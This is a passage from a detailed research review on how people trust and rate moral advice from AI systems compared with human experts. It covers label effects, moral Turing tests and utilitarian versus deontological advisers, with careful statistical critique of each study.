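Allowing for these leanings changes the answer because the odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the average of the odds ratios for the groups within it. Suppose half of all people are sceptics, who choose AI 20% of the time before reading and 50% afterwards. The other half are enthusiasts, who go from 50% to 80%. The odds of choosing AI are multiplied by 4 in each half. In the whole population, the share choosing AI rises from 35% to 65%, an odds ratio of only 3.45.

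Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* notes that it appears even in an ideal randomised trial of any size, so the gap between 2.33 and 2.62 does not point to a mistake or a biased sample. A standard approximation, which *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia* also uses, converts a coefficient from this kind of model into one for the whole population:

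population coefficient ≈ β / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

Here β is the fitted coefficient, 0.962, which is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio 2.62. The variance σ² measures how much leanings differ across participants and dilemmas. The paper reports standard deviations of 0.788 for participants and 0.308 for dilemmas, so σ² = 0.788² + 0.308² = 0.716. The population coefficient is then 0.861, which gives an odds ratio of 2.37. This is close to the raw odds ratio of 2.33, so differences in leaning explain most of the gap between 2.62 and 2.33.

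The raw figure describes the whole group of participants, while the fitted figure describes people and dilemmas with the same underlying leaning. The researchers calculated the fitted figure by comparing different people, so it does not measure how far any one person moved.

### Four dilemmas on which the AI lost ground

On four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read the AI's advice chose the AI less often than a different group did before reading it, and the difference was too large to be explained by sampling error. One dilemma was about moving unattended beach gear that its owners had left to claim a spot. Another was about paying admission to a historical site linked to the Confederacy. If the researchers kept the numbering from their 2023 paper, the other two came from a father unsure whether he had paid the right reward for a stolen bike and from a college department chair who wondered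 about using ChatGPT for administrative tasks.

Meincke and colleagues suggest that these dilemmas were less emotional than the others, such as those about infidelity. They also noticed that the human expert told the reader clearly what to do, while the AI's advice was more abstract.

These two observations could explain different parts of the result. People may be more willing to ask a machine about beach chairs than about an affair, which would give the AI a higher starting point and less room to gain. They may also expect a chatbot to be especially good on the ethics of using chatbots. But a high starting point alone would not make the AI lose ground unless it started above 50%, so the expert's clearer advice may explain the loss. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it rests on only four cases. They could test it by having the AI give firm instructions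 on the same dilemmas.

### Did reading the advice raise trust?

Nobody in the experiment chose an adviser, read the advice and then chose again, so it does not show whether any participant's view of AI changed. Knowledge at Wharton nevertheless reports that initially resistant participants became more accepting as they saw how good the AI's reasoning was, and it concludes that people trust AI's guidance more the more they are exposed to it. Random assignment makes it reasonable to compare the groups' averages, but the 19-point difference can't show how many people would have become more favorable to AI and how many less.

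The question also changed. People who had not read the advice said whom they would rather ask, while people who had read it said which reply was more useful. If everyone would always rather ask a human but found the two replies equally good, the share choosing the AI would be 0% on the first question and about 50% on the second, even though nobody trusted it more. That rise is bigger than the one in the experiment.

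Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this change of question may account for some of the difference. They had registered a slightly different wording in advance. A programming error also removed the attention checks they had planned after each dilemma. They note that inattention may have weakened the effects they found. That is likely if people were equally careless in every group, but the two replies together ran to more than 650 words, so people who had to read them had more reason to skim. Random clicking pushes results towards 50%, which here could have made reading the replies seem to increase support for AI.

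*People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) avoided the change of question, although its topics were social problems rather than moral dilemmas. In one experiment, 1,004 Americans read and rated two answers about fake news, one by a human expert and one by ChatGPT-3.5, without knowing which was which. The researchers then told half of them who had written each answer. Everyone then chose whether a human expert or an AI should advise them on another problem, such as pandemic preparedness or the reception of refugees.

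Among people who had learned the sources, 32% chose an AI adviser, compared with 23% of those who had not. Both groups had read the same answers, so the difference came from knowing the sources. Among those who learned them, each extra point by which they had rated the AI's answer above the human's roughly doubled their odds of choosing an AI adviser. But people who had preferred the human's answer were no more likely to choose AI after learning the sources.

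Böhm and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that good experiences with AI advice make people more willing to ask for it again, provided they know it came from an AI. This claim is narrower than the magazine's, and two thirds of the people who knew the advice came from an AI still chose the human.

### How much a label matters

Meincke and colleagues' comparison of named and hidden sources is much cleaner, because both groups read the same replies and answered the same question. Naming the sources lowered the AI's share from 53.7% to 46.8%. The fitted odds ratio is 1.38, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 1.73, so the effect is probably real but could be small. Hiding the sources doesn't stop people from guessing them. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, about 94% of the mental health clinicians surveyed preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written.

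Labels have had similar effects on personal advice. In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) asked people whether they preferred advice from an AI or a human, on a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). The average was 63 across ten topics and 81 for relationships. Yet people who did not know the sources rated ChatGPT's dating advice above advice from other online participants. The researchers then showed ChatGPT's advice to new readers and told some of them that another online worker had written it. Readers who knew it came from ChatGPT gave it lower average ratings for quality (5.41, compared with 5.74) and especially for authenticity (5.02, compared with 5.78). Authenticity probably fell more because readers can judge quality from the text but have to rely on the label to know whether anyone meant it.

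Studies don't always find the penalty. In Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, people rated advice for a friend facing a breakup. In the first experiment, the label made no significant difference to the quality ratings of 641 people. But the researchers had already excluded 288 others who could not remember what they had been told about the author, which suggests that the label was easy to miss.

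In a second experiment with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon. Advice labeled as human-written averaged 3.91 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.60 for advice labeled as AI-written. The actual author mattered more, with GPT-4's advice averaging 4.05 and people's 3.46. Similarly, in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found advice more credible when it supposedly came from a nurse, but the supposed source mattered less than whether the advice seemed intuitive.

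It is less clear whether people mark AI down or mark experts up. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) favours the second explanation, because AI-written advice got better ratings with an "expert" label than with no label. Böhm and colleagues found the opposite in a study of 1,003 people. Revealing that an AI had written an answer lowered ratings of the author's competence from 5.35 to 4.95 out of 7. Revealing that a human expert had written it raised them from 5.32 to 5.47, but this increase was not statistically significant.

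Böhm and colleagues also conclude that people devalue the AI author but not its advice, since revealing the source had no significant effect on ratings of the content. However, they write that participants rated the content without knowing who the author was. If so, the label could not have affected those ratings, and the finding is little evidence of whether disclosure lowers people's opinion of advice.

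### Should readers learn the source afterwards?

Meincke and colleagues think "premature disclosure" of an AI source could put people off good advice in settings such as healthcare and law. They suggest that organisations could show AI recommendations next to those of human experts and let people consider the arguments before learning who wrote them. They also warn that this approach raises difficult questions about manipulation and fairness.

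The best case for waiting to reveal the source is that an argument is no better or worse for having come from a machine. The man with the trust fund can decide for himself whether his secret deprived his spouse of an informed choice. If he knows from the start that a chatbot made this point, he might dismiss it without thinking. He still learns the source before he acts, so he can take it into account.

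The objection is that many people care who is advising them, and the organisation would be withholding the source because it might change their response. Before reading anything, participants in this experiment preferred a human adviser 72.6% of the time. Someone with that preference might reasonably feel tricked on discovering that advice about their marriage came from a machine. Learning the source later may not undo the advice's influence, since people can be influenced by a model's moral advice without noticing.

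The source can also affect how much weight the advice deserves. A reader can check an argument without knowing its source, but when an adviser expresses sympathy or draws on experience, it matters whether the adviser is a person. Following its prompt, GPT-4 praised the honesty of the man with the trust fund in the first person. A reader who did not know the source would naturally take this as one person's respect for another.

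There is also no good evidence that waiting to reveal the sources would work. In the main experiment, the researchers either named the sources from the start or never revealed them. Böhm and colleagues found that revealing the sources late made people more willing to choose an AI adviser than never revealing them. But no group in their experiment knew the sources from the start, so the results don't show whether the delay helped.

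Disclosing AI's role after people have read a text can also reduce their trust in its author. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to read letters, essays and other texts and rate their supposed human authors. They then told readers how much of each text AI had written or edited and had them rate the author again. Trust fell more when readers were told that AI had contributed a larger share, and it fell most for personal messages such as thank-you letters. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology after hearing that AI had contributed 10% of it.

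These readers were judging a person who seemed to have let a machine write for them, rather than a machine's own advice. Nakano and colleagues also had no group that learned about the AI before reading, so they can't show that finding out late made the loss of trust worse. But if an organisation hides an AI source until the end, readers may react to the organisation much as these readers did to the author.

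A more honest version would first tell people that an AI wrote one of the two replies, then reveal which one after they had chosen. Anyone who did not want a machine's advice could decline to take part, and everyone else could judge the arguments without labels. Meincke and colleagues did not test this. It would also not help someone who asks ChatGPT about their marriage, because they already know where the answer comes from.

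## Blind comparisons of AI and human moral judgments

In two studies, people judged unlabelled moral answers and guessed whether each came from a person or a machine. Both studies varied the kind of question, so they can show whether AI answers do better on some kinds than on others when no label affects the judgments.

### The moral Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a computer passes a test of intelligence if human judges cannot tell its replies from a person's. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested a version limited to moral discussion. They noted that a machine could fail this test by giving better answers than people do, because judges might identify it by the quality of its answers. They therefore also proposed a comparative test, in which judges say which answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

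A machine can pass one of these tests and fail the other, as GPT-4 did in the first study.

### Explaining why an act is wrong

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short answers, each pair explaining why a particular act was or wasn't wrong. The researchers had classed five of the acts as moral transgressions, including robbing a man at gunpoint and shooting a dog, and the other five as breaches of social convention only, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant.

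People typically judge moral transgressions to be wrong whatever the authorities say, and conventional ones to be wrong only because they break a social norm. This distinction is close to the one between objective and subjective questions, and the students in Goodwin and Darley's study treated moral statements as more objective than conventions. But Aharoni and colleagues did not ask their participants whether any of the ten questions had a correct answer.

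The human answers came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. For each act, trained raters picked the best human answer, whereas the researchers always used GPT-4's first answer. They asked GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters because it had been writing much longer answers than the students, but its answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'.

The student and GPT-4 both wrote that the robbery was wrong. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the man's right to safety and autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would prolong a cycle of addiction and harm.

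In the first stage, participants did not know that AI had written any of the responses. They answered ten questions about each pair, such as which response they agreed with more, and could choose either response or neither. If each choice of GPT-4 counts as +1 and each choice of the student as −1, a participant's total for a question ranges from −10 to +10.

| Question | GPT-4's average lead |
|---|---|
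| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Agree with more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Better person | 1.08 |

All of these leads were statistically significant. There was no significant difference on the other three questions, which were about compassion, emotion and bias. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, at least against undergraduates.

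GPT-4's lead was consistent but not overwhelming. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect size (0.64), but this mainly reflects how consistently participants favored GPT-4 rather than how strongly. A participant with the average score who always picked a side would have favored GPT-4 about six times out of ten for agreement and 5.6 times out of ten for virtue.

Some of GPT-4's lead may come from its writing style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a 2025 reply in the same journal, attributes the apparent superiority to style. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style and content are hard to separate. The two answers about the robbery condemn it on similar grounds, but "personal autonomy" sounds more expert than "an innocent man". An effect of style would fit the ratings, in which GPT-4 led by a wide margin on intelligence and rationality but did not lead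 on compassion. Researchers could test for this effect by rewriting the students' answers in GPT-4's style while keeping their reasons the same.

Aharoni and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better on the moral transgressions, where its median lead in overall quality was 0.90, than on the conventional ones, where it was 0.40. There were five acts of each kind, so the score could range from −5 to +5. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its moral judgments more impartially and with more nuance than the students did.

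The difference between 0.90 and 0.40 is very unlikely to be due to chance in who took part. But every participant read the same ten pairs, so the result is much weaker evidence about other acts. A couple of weak student answers about robbery or arson could have produced the difference.

### Spotting the machine

After rating the answers, participants guessed what kind of person had written them. The options were high school students, undergraduates, philosophy graduate students and "some other source". Only seven of the 286 participants suggested an AI, so nearly everyone had judged the answers without suspecting one. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it.

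Participants were right 71% of the time on average, although the researchers had predicted that they would do no better than chance. Accuracy ranged from 58% for the answers about setting a fire to 82% for those about trying on a shirt in a store. It was slightly higher for conventional transgressions (73%) than for moral ones (70%).

GPT-4 therefore failed the original version of the test. Aharoni and colleagues think participants may have recognized GPT-4 because its answers seemed better, the problem Allen, Varner and Zinser had foreseen. But 70% of participants said the answers differed in word choice, and as many mentioned length. They gave these explanations after the fact, though GPT-4's answers were a quarter longer.

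The 71% probably overstates how easily people would spot a single AI answer. Participants always saw a human answer beside it, and anyone who noticed GPT-4's style in one pair could look for it in the other nine. Almost nobody noticed that an AI had written some of the answers when they hadn't been warned.

At the end, participants rated how willing they were to consider asking an AI for moral advice, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The average was 2.38, below the midpoint, "somewhat". They also thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence (2.62), and most did not use chatbots regularly.

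As in the Ethicist experiment, people liked the AI's unlabelled answers but were reluctant to ask it for advice. Participants reported their willingness to ask only once, so the survey can't show whether reading GPT-4's answers changed it.

Aharoni and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-4 has moral intelligence, noting that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral transgressions from conventional ones. They worry that people who find a model's moral writing virtuous and trustworthy may act on bad advice from it. The experiment shows that people do find such writing virtuous and trustworthy, but participants didn't have to act on any advice.

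### From buying a computer to the footbridge

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used a wider range of questions, taking 60 scenarios from a 2004 study by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues. In one non-moral scenario, someone decides whether to wait for a promotion before buying a new computer. In an impersonal moral scenario, someone can turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In a personal moral scenario, someone can save the five only by pushing a person off a bridge into the boxcar's path.

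Thirty people answered each scenario with a yes or no and a short justification. The researchers also gave each scenario 30 times to each of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Between February and May 2024, they showed the answers to 230 new participants, nine in ten of them in the UK. Each participant read about 45 answers, roughly half of them by AI. For each answer, they said whether a person or an AI had written it, whether they agreed with the verdict and whether they agreed with the justification.

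These readers were less blind than Aharoni and colleagues' participants. They knew from the start that AI had written some of the answers, and they earned five cents for every correct guess, so they were trying to identify the AI answers while they judged.

In the first experiment, 77 readers compared answers from people and davinci-002 and identified the author correctly 64% of the time. In the second, 76 readers did the same with davinci-003 and were right 71% of the time, even though it was the more advanced model. Readers recognized davinci-003 more easily on moral scenarios than on non-moral ones.

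The readers tended to suspect that an AI had written an answer when it was long, had no typos, avoided the first person or repeated the question's wording. When asked about leaving a man by the side of the road to protect a car's leather seats, davinci-003 answered that this was "not appropriate" and explained at length that human life matters more than the seats.

In the third experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5 disguise davinci-002's answers by cutting them to under 120 characters and adding a few typos. Another 77 readers did worse at identifying the AI's answers. Their accuracy on the personal dilemmas fell below 60% but was still better than chance.

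### Agreement by kind of question

Garcia and colleagues scored agreement as 1 if a reader accepted both the verdict and the justification, 0.5 if they accepted only one, and 0 if they accepted neither. They compared scores by who actually wrote each answer and by who the reader thought wrote it. The table gives the results of the first two experiments together, as standardised differences (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

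| Scenarios | By real author | By believed author |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | Agreed more with people (0.58) | Agreed more with supposed people (0.67) |
| Impersonal moral | No significant difference (0.19) | Agreed more with supposed people (0.31) |
| Personal moral | Agreed more with AI (0.49) | Agreed more with supposed people (0.50) |

An early version of the paper, from 2024, reported that readers preferred the models' answers. The published version reports no overall preference for human answers and limits the preference for AI to the personal dilemmas. *A Moral Turing Test to assess How Subjective Belief and Objective Source*, a later preprint of the same study, had already made this change. Garcia and colleagues had finished collecting data by May 2024, so they must have changed how they analysed or summarised the results rather than added participants. The published breakdown is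 the better guide because readers favoured people's answers on everyday choices, which a single preference for the models' answers would hide.

The preference for AI on personal dilemmas was clear for davinci-003 (0.67) but not statistically significant for davinci-002 (0.31). Garcia and colleagues suggest that readers may value deliberate reasoning when their intuitions about a dilemma conflict.

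Readers may have agreed with davinci-003 more often because it rejected the harmful act in personal dilemmas more consistently than the human respondents did. A source that always gives the popular verdict will win more agreement than a group of people who differ. Suppose 75% of people think it is wrong to push the man off the bridge. On average, readers will agree with a randomly chosen person's verdict 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), and with a model whose verdict is always "wrong" 75% of the time. The model would gain 12.5 percentage points even if its reasoning were no better. Comparing only answers that reached the same verdict would show whether readers also preferred the model's reasons.

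In the third experiment, readers no longer preferred the AI's answers on personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of the language affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems. But the disguised answers came from davinci-002, whose answers readers had not significantly preferred in the first place. Cutting them to 120 characters could also have removed reasons along with the polished wording.

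### Suspicion and disagreement

In all three kinds of scenario, readers agreed less with answers they thought an AI had written. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias and suggest that people favour humans as their own group. They also describe a paradox in which readers prefer AI's judgments on hard dilemmas but believe the judgments they accept came from people.

The paradox is weaker when the two models are considered separately. On personal dilemmas, readers significantly preferred davinci-003's answers, but agreed about equally with answers they attributed to people and to AI (0.11, not significant). With davinci-002, they strongly favoured answers they attributed to people (0.84), but did not significantly prefer the answers the model actually wrote. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects came from different models.

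The comparison by believed author also partly reflects who really wrote the answers, because readers often guessed correctly. If half the answers are by AI and readers identify both kinds with accuracy a, then correct guesses alone produce this difference:

agreement with supposed humans − agreement with supposed AI = (2a − 1) × (agreement with real humans − agreement with real AI)

At 71% accuracy, 2a − 1 is 0.42, so if readers agreed with people's answers 10 points more often on non-moral scenarios, the answers they attributed to people would come out about 4 points ahead even if readers had no bias. On personal dilemmas, where readers preferred davinci-003's answers, the same effect would favour the answers they attributed to AI and could hide a real bias of similar size. The strongest evidence linking suspicion to disagreement is therefore the result for davinci-002 on personal dilemmas.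 Readers agreed with its actual answers at least as much as with people's, so correct guesses cannot explain why they favoured the answers they attributed to people.

Even that result doesn't show whether the suspicion or the disagreement came first. A reader who suspects a machine may become less willing to agree, or a reader who finds a justification cold or wrong may conclude that no person would have written it. Readers earned money for correct guesses, so they had a reason to use any clue, including their own dislike of an answer.

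The second process could produce a large difference by itself. Suppose a reader agrees with 140 of 200 answers, and guesses that AI wrote 63 of those 140 (45%) and 36 of the other 60 (60%). The reader then agrees with 64% of the answers they attributed to AI and 76% of those they attributed to humans, even though the guesses had no influence on agreement.

The wording of the answers offers some indirect evidence on whether suspecting AI lowers agreement. Long answers without typos or first-person pronouns made readers suspect AI, so readers should have agreed with them less if suspicion had this effect. Garcia and colleagues found no such drop in agreement, except for first-person wording in the third experiment. They still conclude that these features affect acceptability by changing what readers believe about the source.

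Their data neither show this nor rule it out. If readers attributed long answers to AI 20 points more often, and suspecting AI authorship lowered agreement by 10 points, long answers would lose only 2 points of agreement. An experiment of this size would probably not detect that. Long answers might also be more persuasive, which would offset the loss.

### Assigning the label instead

Randomly assigning what readers are told about the source shows how the label affects their opinion of the text, because their opinion cannot affect the label. In the Ethicist experiment, which used this method, naming the sources lowered the share of choices that favoured AI by 7 percentage points. Festor and colleagues also varied the label independently of the real author. Advice about a breakup scored 3.41 out of 5 for emotional empathy when readers thought a person had written it and 3.08 when they thought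 an AI had.

In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people who read comments containing logical fallacies trusted the comments less when they were labeled as written by an AI alone than when they were labeled as written by a person with AI help.

For moral dilemmas, the effect of labeling advice as a chatbot's depends on what researchers ask participants to rate. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants received identical advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. Among those who followed advice that included an argument, ChatGPT scored lower than the advisor for moral authority (2.79 out of 6, compared with 3.19), but its advice was rated more plausible (4.31, compared with 3.79). Since these ratings cover only people who followed the advice, one possible reason is that people needed to find it more convincing to follow a chatbot.

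Believing that an AI wrote something can therefore lower people's opinion of it. This probably explains some of the disagreement that Garcia and colleagues found, though how much is unknown. They could find out by randomly labeling the same justifications as human-written or AI-written, although being told that an AI wrote a text may affect readers more than their own guess, which they know might be wrong.

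Garcia and colleagues also did not register their analyses in advance, and they warn that the results may be specific to GPT-3.5. Later models can write much better justifications, which might change how often readers recognize them as AI-written and how much readers agree with them. Garcia and colleagues think the effect of who readers believe wrote a justification is the finding most likely to hold for newer models, because it depends, in their view, on attitudes to AI rather than on how well a model writes.

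### Moral weight and objectivity

In both studies, unlabelled AI answers compared best with human answers on the most serious moral questions. GPT-4 outperformed the students by more on robbery and arson than on table manners, and GPT-3.5 did better than people on personal dilemmas but worse on everyday choices. The public's reluctance to let machines make moral decisions therefore doesn't seem to come from a belief that machines write worse moral answers than people do.

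Suspecting that an answer came from an AI did not clearly lower people's opinion of it more on moral questions than on non-moral ones. The gap between how people judged answers they attributed to an AI and answers they attributed to a human was largest for non-moral scenarios, though correct guesses about authorship may have inflated it there.

Dividing the scenarios into moral and non-moral does not separate objective questions from subjective ones. Whether to buy a computer now or later is subjective because it depends on the buyer's priorities, but it isn't a moral question. The moral scenarios also differ. Nearly everyone would help the man by the roadside, while the footbridge case has divided philosophers for decades. Participants read the same justifications whether they thought the footbridge question had a correct answer or thought the answer depended on the culture, and Garcia and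 colleagues did not ask which view they held.

Thirty people gave a verdict on each scenario, so the existing data could at least separate clear questions from contested ones. But with a sample that small, an even split has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The data would be precise enough to distinguish the footbridge scenario from the roadside one, if opinion on them differs as much as it seems to, but not to rank the scenarios in between.

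### Agreement without confidence

Neither study measured how sure readers were that a moral answer was right. Aharoni and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence on a five-point scale, but only in their guesses about which answer the computer had written.

A reader who barely agrees that pushing the man off the bridge is wrong clicks the same "yes" as a reader who is certain, but the two would react very differently to a good opposing argument.

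Agreement also doesn't show that the answer affected readers' views. Most readers presumably thought armed robbery was wrong before GPT-4 explained why. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers would need to ask people how sure they were before and after reading it.

Garcia and colleagues' scoring also assigns 0.5 both to a reader who accepts the verdict but rejects the reasons and to one who finds the reasons sound but draws the opposite conclusion. This difference matters for advice, because the first reader might follow the model while thinking it reasons badly, and the second might learn something from it but do the opposite.

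## How an adviser's verdict and reasons affect trust

Readers of moral advice can usually see which side the adviser takes and why. On a contested question, where nobody can look up the answer, they may judge the adviser mainly by whether it agrees with them.

### Utilitarian and deontological advisers

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports the four studies that the University of Kent summarised. All 2,604 participants lived in the United Kingdom. The studies compared utilitarian advice, which is to do whatever has the best overall outcome even if this means harming someone, with deontological advice, which is to keep to moral rules or duties even if the outcome is worse.

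In the first study, 1,008 people each read two dilemmas. One was about killing someone as a means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find the people hiding in a cellar. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a hospital room with six patients into a room with one person.

Participants gave their own verdict on each dilemma and then read an adviser's. The researchers described the advisers as trained human experts to some participants and as AIs to the rest. Myers and Everett wrote all the advice themselves, without using a language model. The utilitarian advisers appealed to the greater good, and the deontological ones said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Human and AI advisers gave the same justifications, so differences in trust between them came from how the researchers had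 described them.

Participants rated each adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. They trusted AI advisers less than human ones, were less willing to trust them on other issues, and put more blame on anyone who followed their advice. A second study with 1,030 people had the same results. For two groups of equal size, the published F statistics convert into standardised differences:

d ≈ 2√(F / df)

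first study: 2√(41.75 / 1004) = 0.41

second study: 2√(50.07 / 1026) = 0.44

Both effects are between small and medium by the usual conventions. The coefficients in the paper are lower (0.12 and 0.29), probably because each applies to only one combination of advice and dilemma. Participants also tended to rate the AI advisers above the midpoint of the scale, so they trusted them somewhat, but less than they trusted human advisers.

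Each adviser gave a single scripted recommendation, which is not how people use chatbots. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) states the opposite result in its title, so the preference for humans may depend partly on the format.

### Agreement counts for more than the label

In the side-effect dilemmas, 70% of participants favoured the utilitarian option and 18% opposed it, and participants trusted utilitarian advisers more. When the killing was a means to an end, 42% favoured the utilitarian option and 46% opposed it, and participants trusted utilitarian advisers less.

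The second study replaced the side-effect dilemmas with two about helping. In one, a man has saved money for charity and can either give it to a malaria fund that would save many children or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Only 22% of answers to these dilemmas favoured the greater good, and participants again trusted utilitarian advisers less.

Myers and Everett scored how closely each participant's verdict matched the adviser's. Their F statistics give a rough estimate of how much of the variation in trust each factor explained, leaving out variation explained by the other factors.

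| Dilemmas | Human or AI adviser | Agreement with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, death as a side effect | 5% | 17% |
| Study 1, killing as a means | 1% | 24% |
| Study 2, killing as a means | 4% | 28% |
| Study 2, helping strangers | 4% | 18% |

Agreement explained at least three times as much as the label did in every row. Participants gave their verdicts before they saw the advice, so trust in an adviser can't have caused them to agree with it.

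People judge human decision-makers in the same way. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) found that deontologists and utilitarians each favoured people who shared their moral approach. Participants' own moral preferences affected trust much more than the details of the dilemma did.

In Myers and Everett's helping dilemmas, disagreement accounted for all of the lower trust in utilitarian advisers. When advisers recommended killing one person to save others, participants trusted them slightly less even after accounting for disagreement. In the second study, this penalty was roughly 0.34 standard deviations for human advisers and 0.11 for AI ones. Myers and Everett suggest that the penalty was smaller for AI because people expect AI to be utilitarian. Participants were indeed more surprised when an AI gave deontological advice.

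Even this small penalty is uncertain. For the helping dilemmas, the paper reports an F of 74.49 with a p-value of .861, which can't both come from the same test. The F may come from an earlier calculation that didn't account for agreement. If so, the F values behind the remaining penalty could have the same problem.

### Whether one good answer earns trust

Participants also said whether they expected the adviser to share their view on a different moral problem. Myers and Everett write that the more people agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree again, but the more they agreed with an AI adviser, the less they expected to. Myers and Everett conclude that people think a good answer is more likely to be a fluke when it comes from an AI than from a human.

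The difference between human and AI advisers was small, with standardised coefficients of 0.10 in the first study and 0.19 in the second. A cautious conclusion is that agreeing with an AI once reassures people less than agreeing with a human once.

People can reasonably trust an AI adviser less than a human one, even when both agree with them, if they started out less sure that the AI shares their values. Suppose an adviser who shares a reader's values agrees with the reader 90% of the time, and one who doesn't agrees 50% of the time. The reader starts out 70% sure that a human adviser shares their values and 30% sure that an AI does. After one agreement with each, these figures rise to 81% and 44%, so the reader should expect to agree with the human 82% of the time and with the AI 67% of the time.

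But the agreement should still make the reader slightly more optimistic about the AI, since the expected figure beforehand was 62%. If agreeing with an AI really made people less confident of agreeing again, different starting beliefs alone could not explain it.

Some participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, also did not fully trust advice they found sensible. One thought the robot adviser probably had decent information behind its suggestion but did "not completely trust the moral reasoning". Another wrote, "He only sees the end goal."

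Myers and Everett's last two studies let participants compare advisers' answers to several versions of a dilemma. The final study had 377 participants. In its first version, a gunman offers to call off an explosion if an employee called James kills a randomly chosen colleague, which would save five others. A second version changed James to Julie, which should make no moral difference, and a third raised the number saved to about 1,000.

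Of four advisers, one always approved of the killing, one always rejected it, one approved only when it would save 1,000 people, and one approved only when the killer was a woman. Participants most trusted the adviser who always rejected the killing and least trusted the one whose answer depended on the killer's sex. They agreed about equally with the adviser who always rejected the killing and the one who approved only to save 1,000 people, but trusted the first significantly more.

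After the researchers accounted for agreement, the pattern of answers still explained about 42% of the remaining variation in trust, while agreement explained about 1%. This suggests that consistency can matter as well as agreement. The result probably overstates the effect of consistency, because participants saw a summary of how each adviser's answers changed right before rating the advisers. Someone who asks a chatbot about one problem has no such set of answers to compare.

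### Trust in twelve countries

In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, Claessens and colleagues (2026) studied 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. Myers and Everett described their British results in similar terms, but utilitarian advice did not significantly widen the overall gap in trust between human and AI advisers in either of their first two studies.

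Participants in the 12 countries trusted AI advisers less, but they still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) add in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that judgments moved by similar amounts after human and AI advice.

An average over 12 countries can hide large differences between them. Everett and colleagues cite a systematic review in which average trust in AI systems ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. Trust in AI was also higher in several emerging economies, including India.

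However, general trust in AI poorly predicts trust in its advice on ethics. In an experiment that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised, participants from India trusted the abilities of human experts more, while participants from OECD countries (mostly rich ones) trusted those of AI advisers more. But neither group showed much preference for humans or AI when relying on the advice.

Everett and colleagues warn that people in different countries may use rating scales differently. This is a bigger problem for comparing Spain with Malaysia than for comparing human and AI advisers within Spain, because if people in Spain tended to give low ratings, they would rate both kinds of adviser lower.

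### Separating the decision from the reasons

In Myers and Everett's first two studies, a utilitarian verdict always came with a utilitarian reason, so participants who distrusted a utilitarian adviser could have been objecting to either or both. These studies therefore don't establish on their own what Everett told the University of Kent, that trust in AI depends on "whether people feel comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning the AI uses".

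*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, from November 2026, describes an experiment that separates the effect of an adviser's verdict from the effect of its reasons. The researchers gave 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom a 21-item questionnaire about their values, followed by eight everyday dilemmas on which people could reasonably disagree.

One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a work presentation. The researchers treated this as a conflict between benevolence and achievement, and assumed that going to the party fit the values of anyone who scored higher on benevolence. Each participant then read replies from three AI advisers and chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision. The table shows the replies for someone who puts benevolence first, and how often participants chose each type of adviser across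 all eight dilemmas.

| What the adviser shares | Decision | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows you care about your friend | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Going shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself | 40% |

Participants chose the reasons-only adviser 10 percentage points more often than the decision-only adviser (p = .002) and 8 points more often than the adviser that gave both a decision and reasons (p = .006). The researchers suggest that people may want to hear an alternative, as long as it is based on values they hold.

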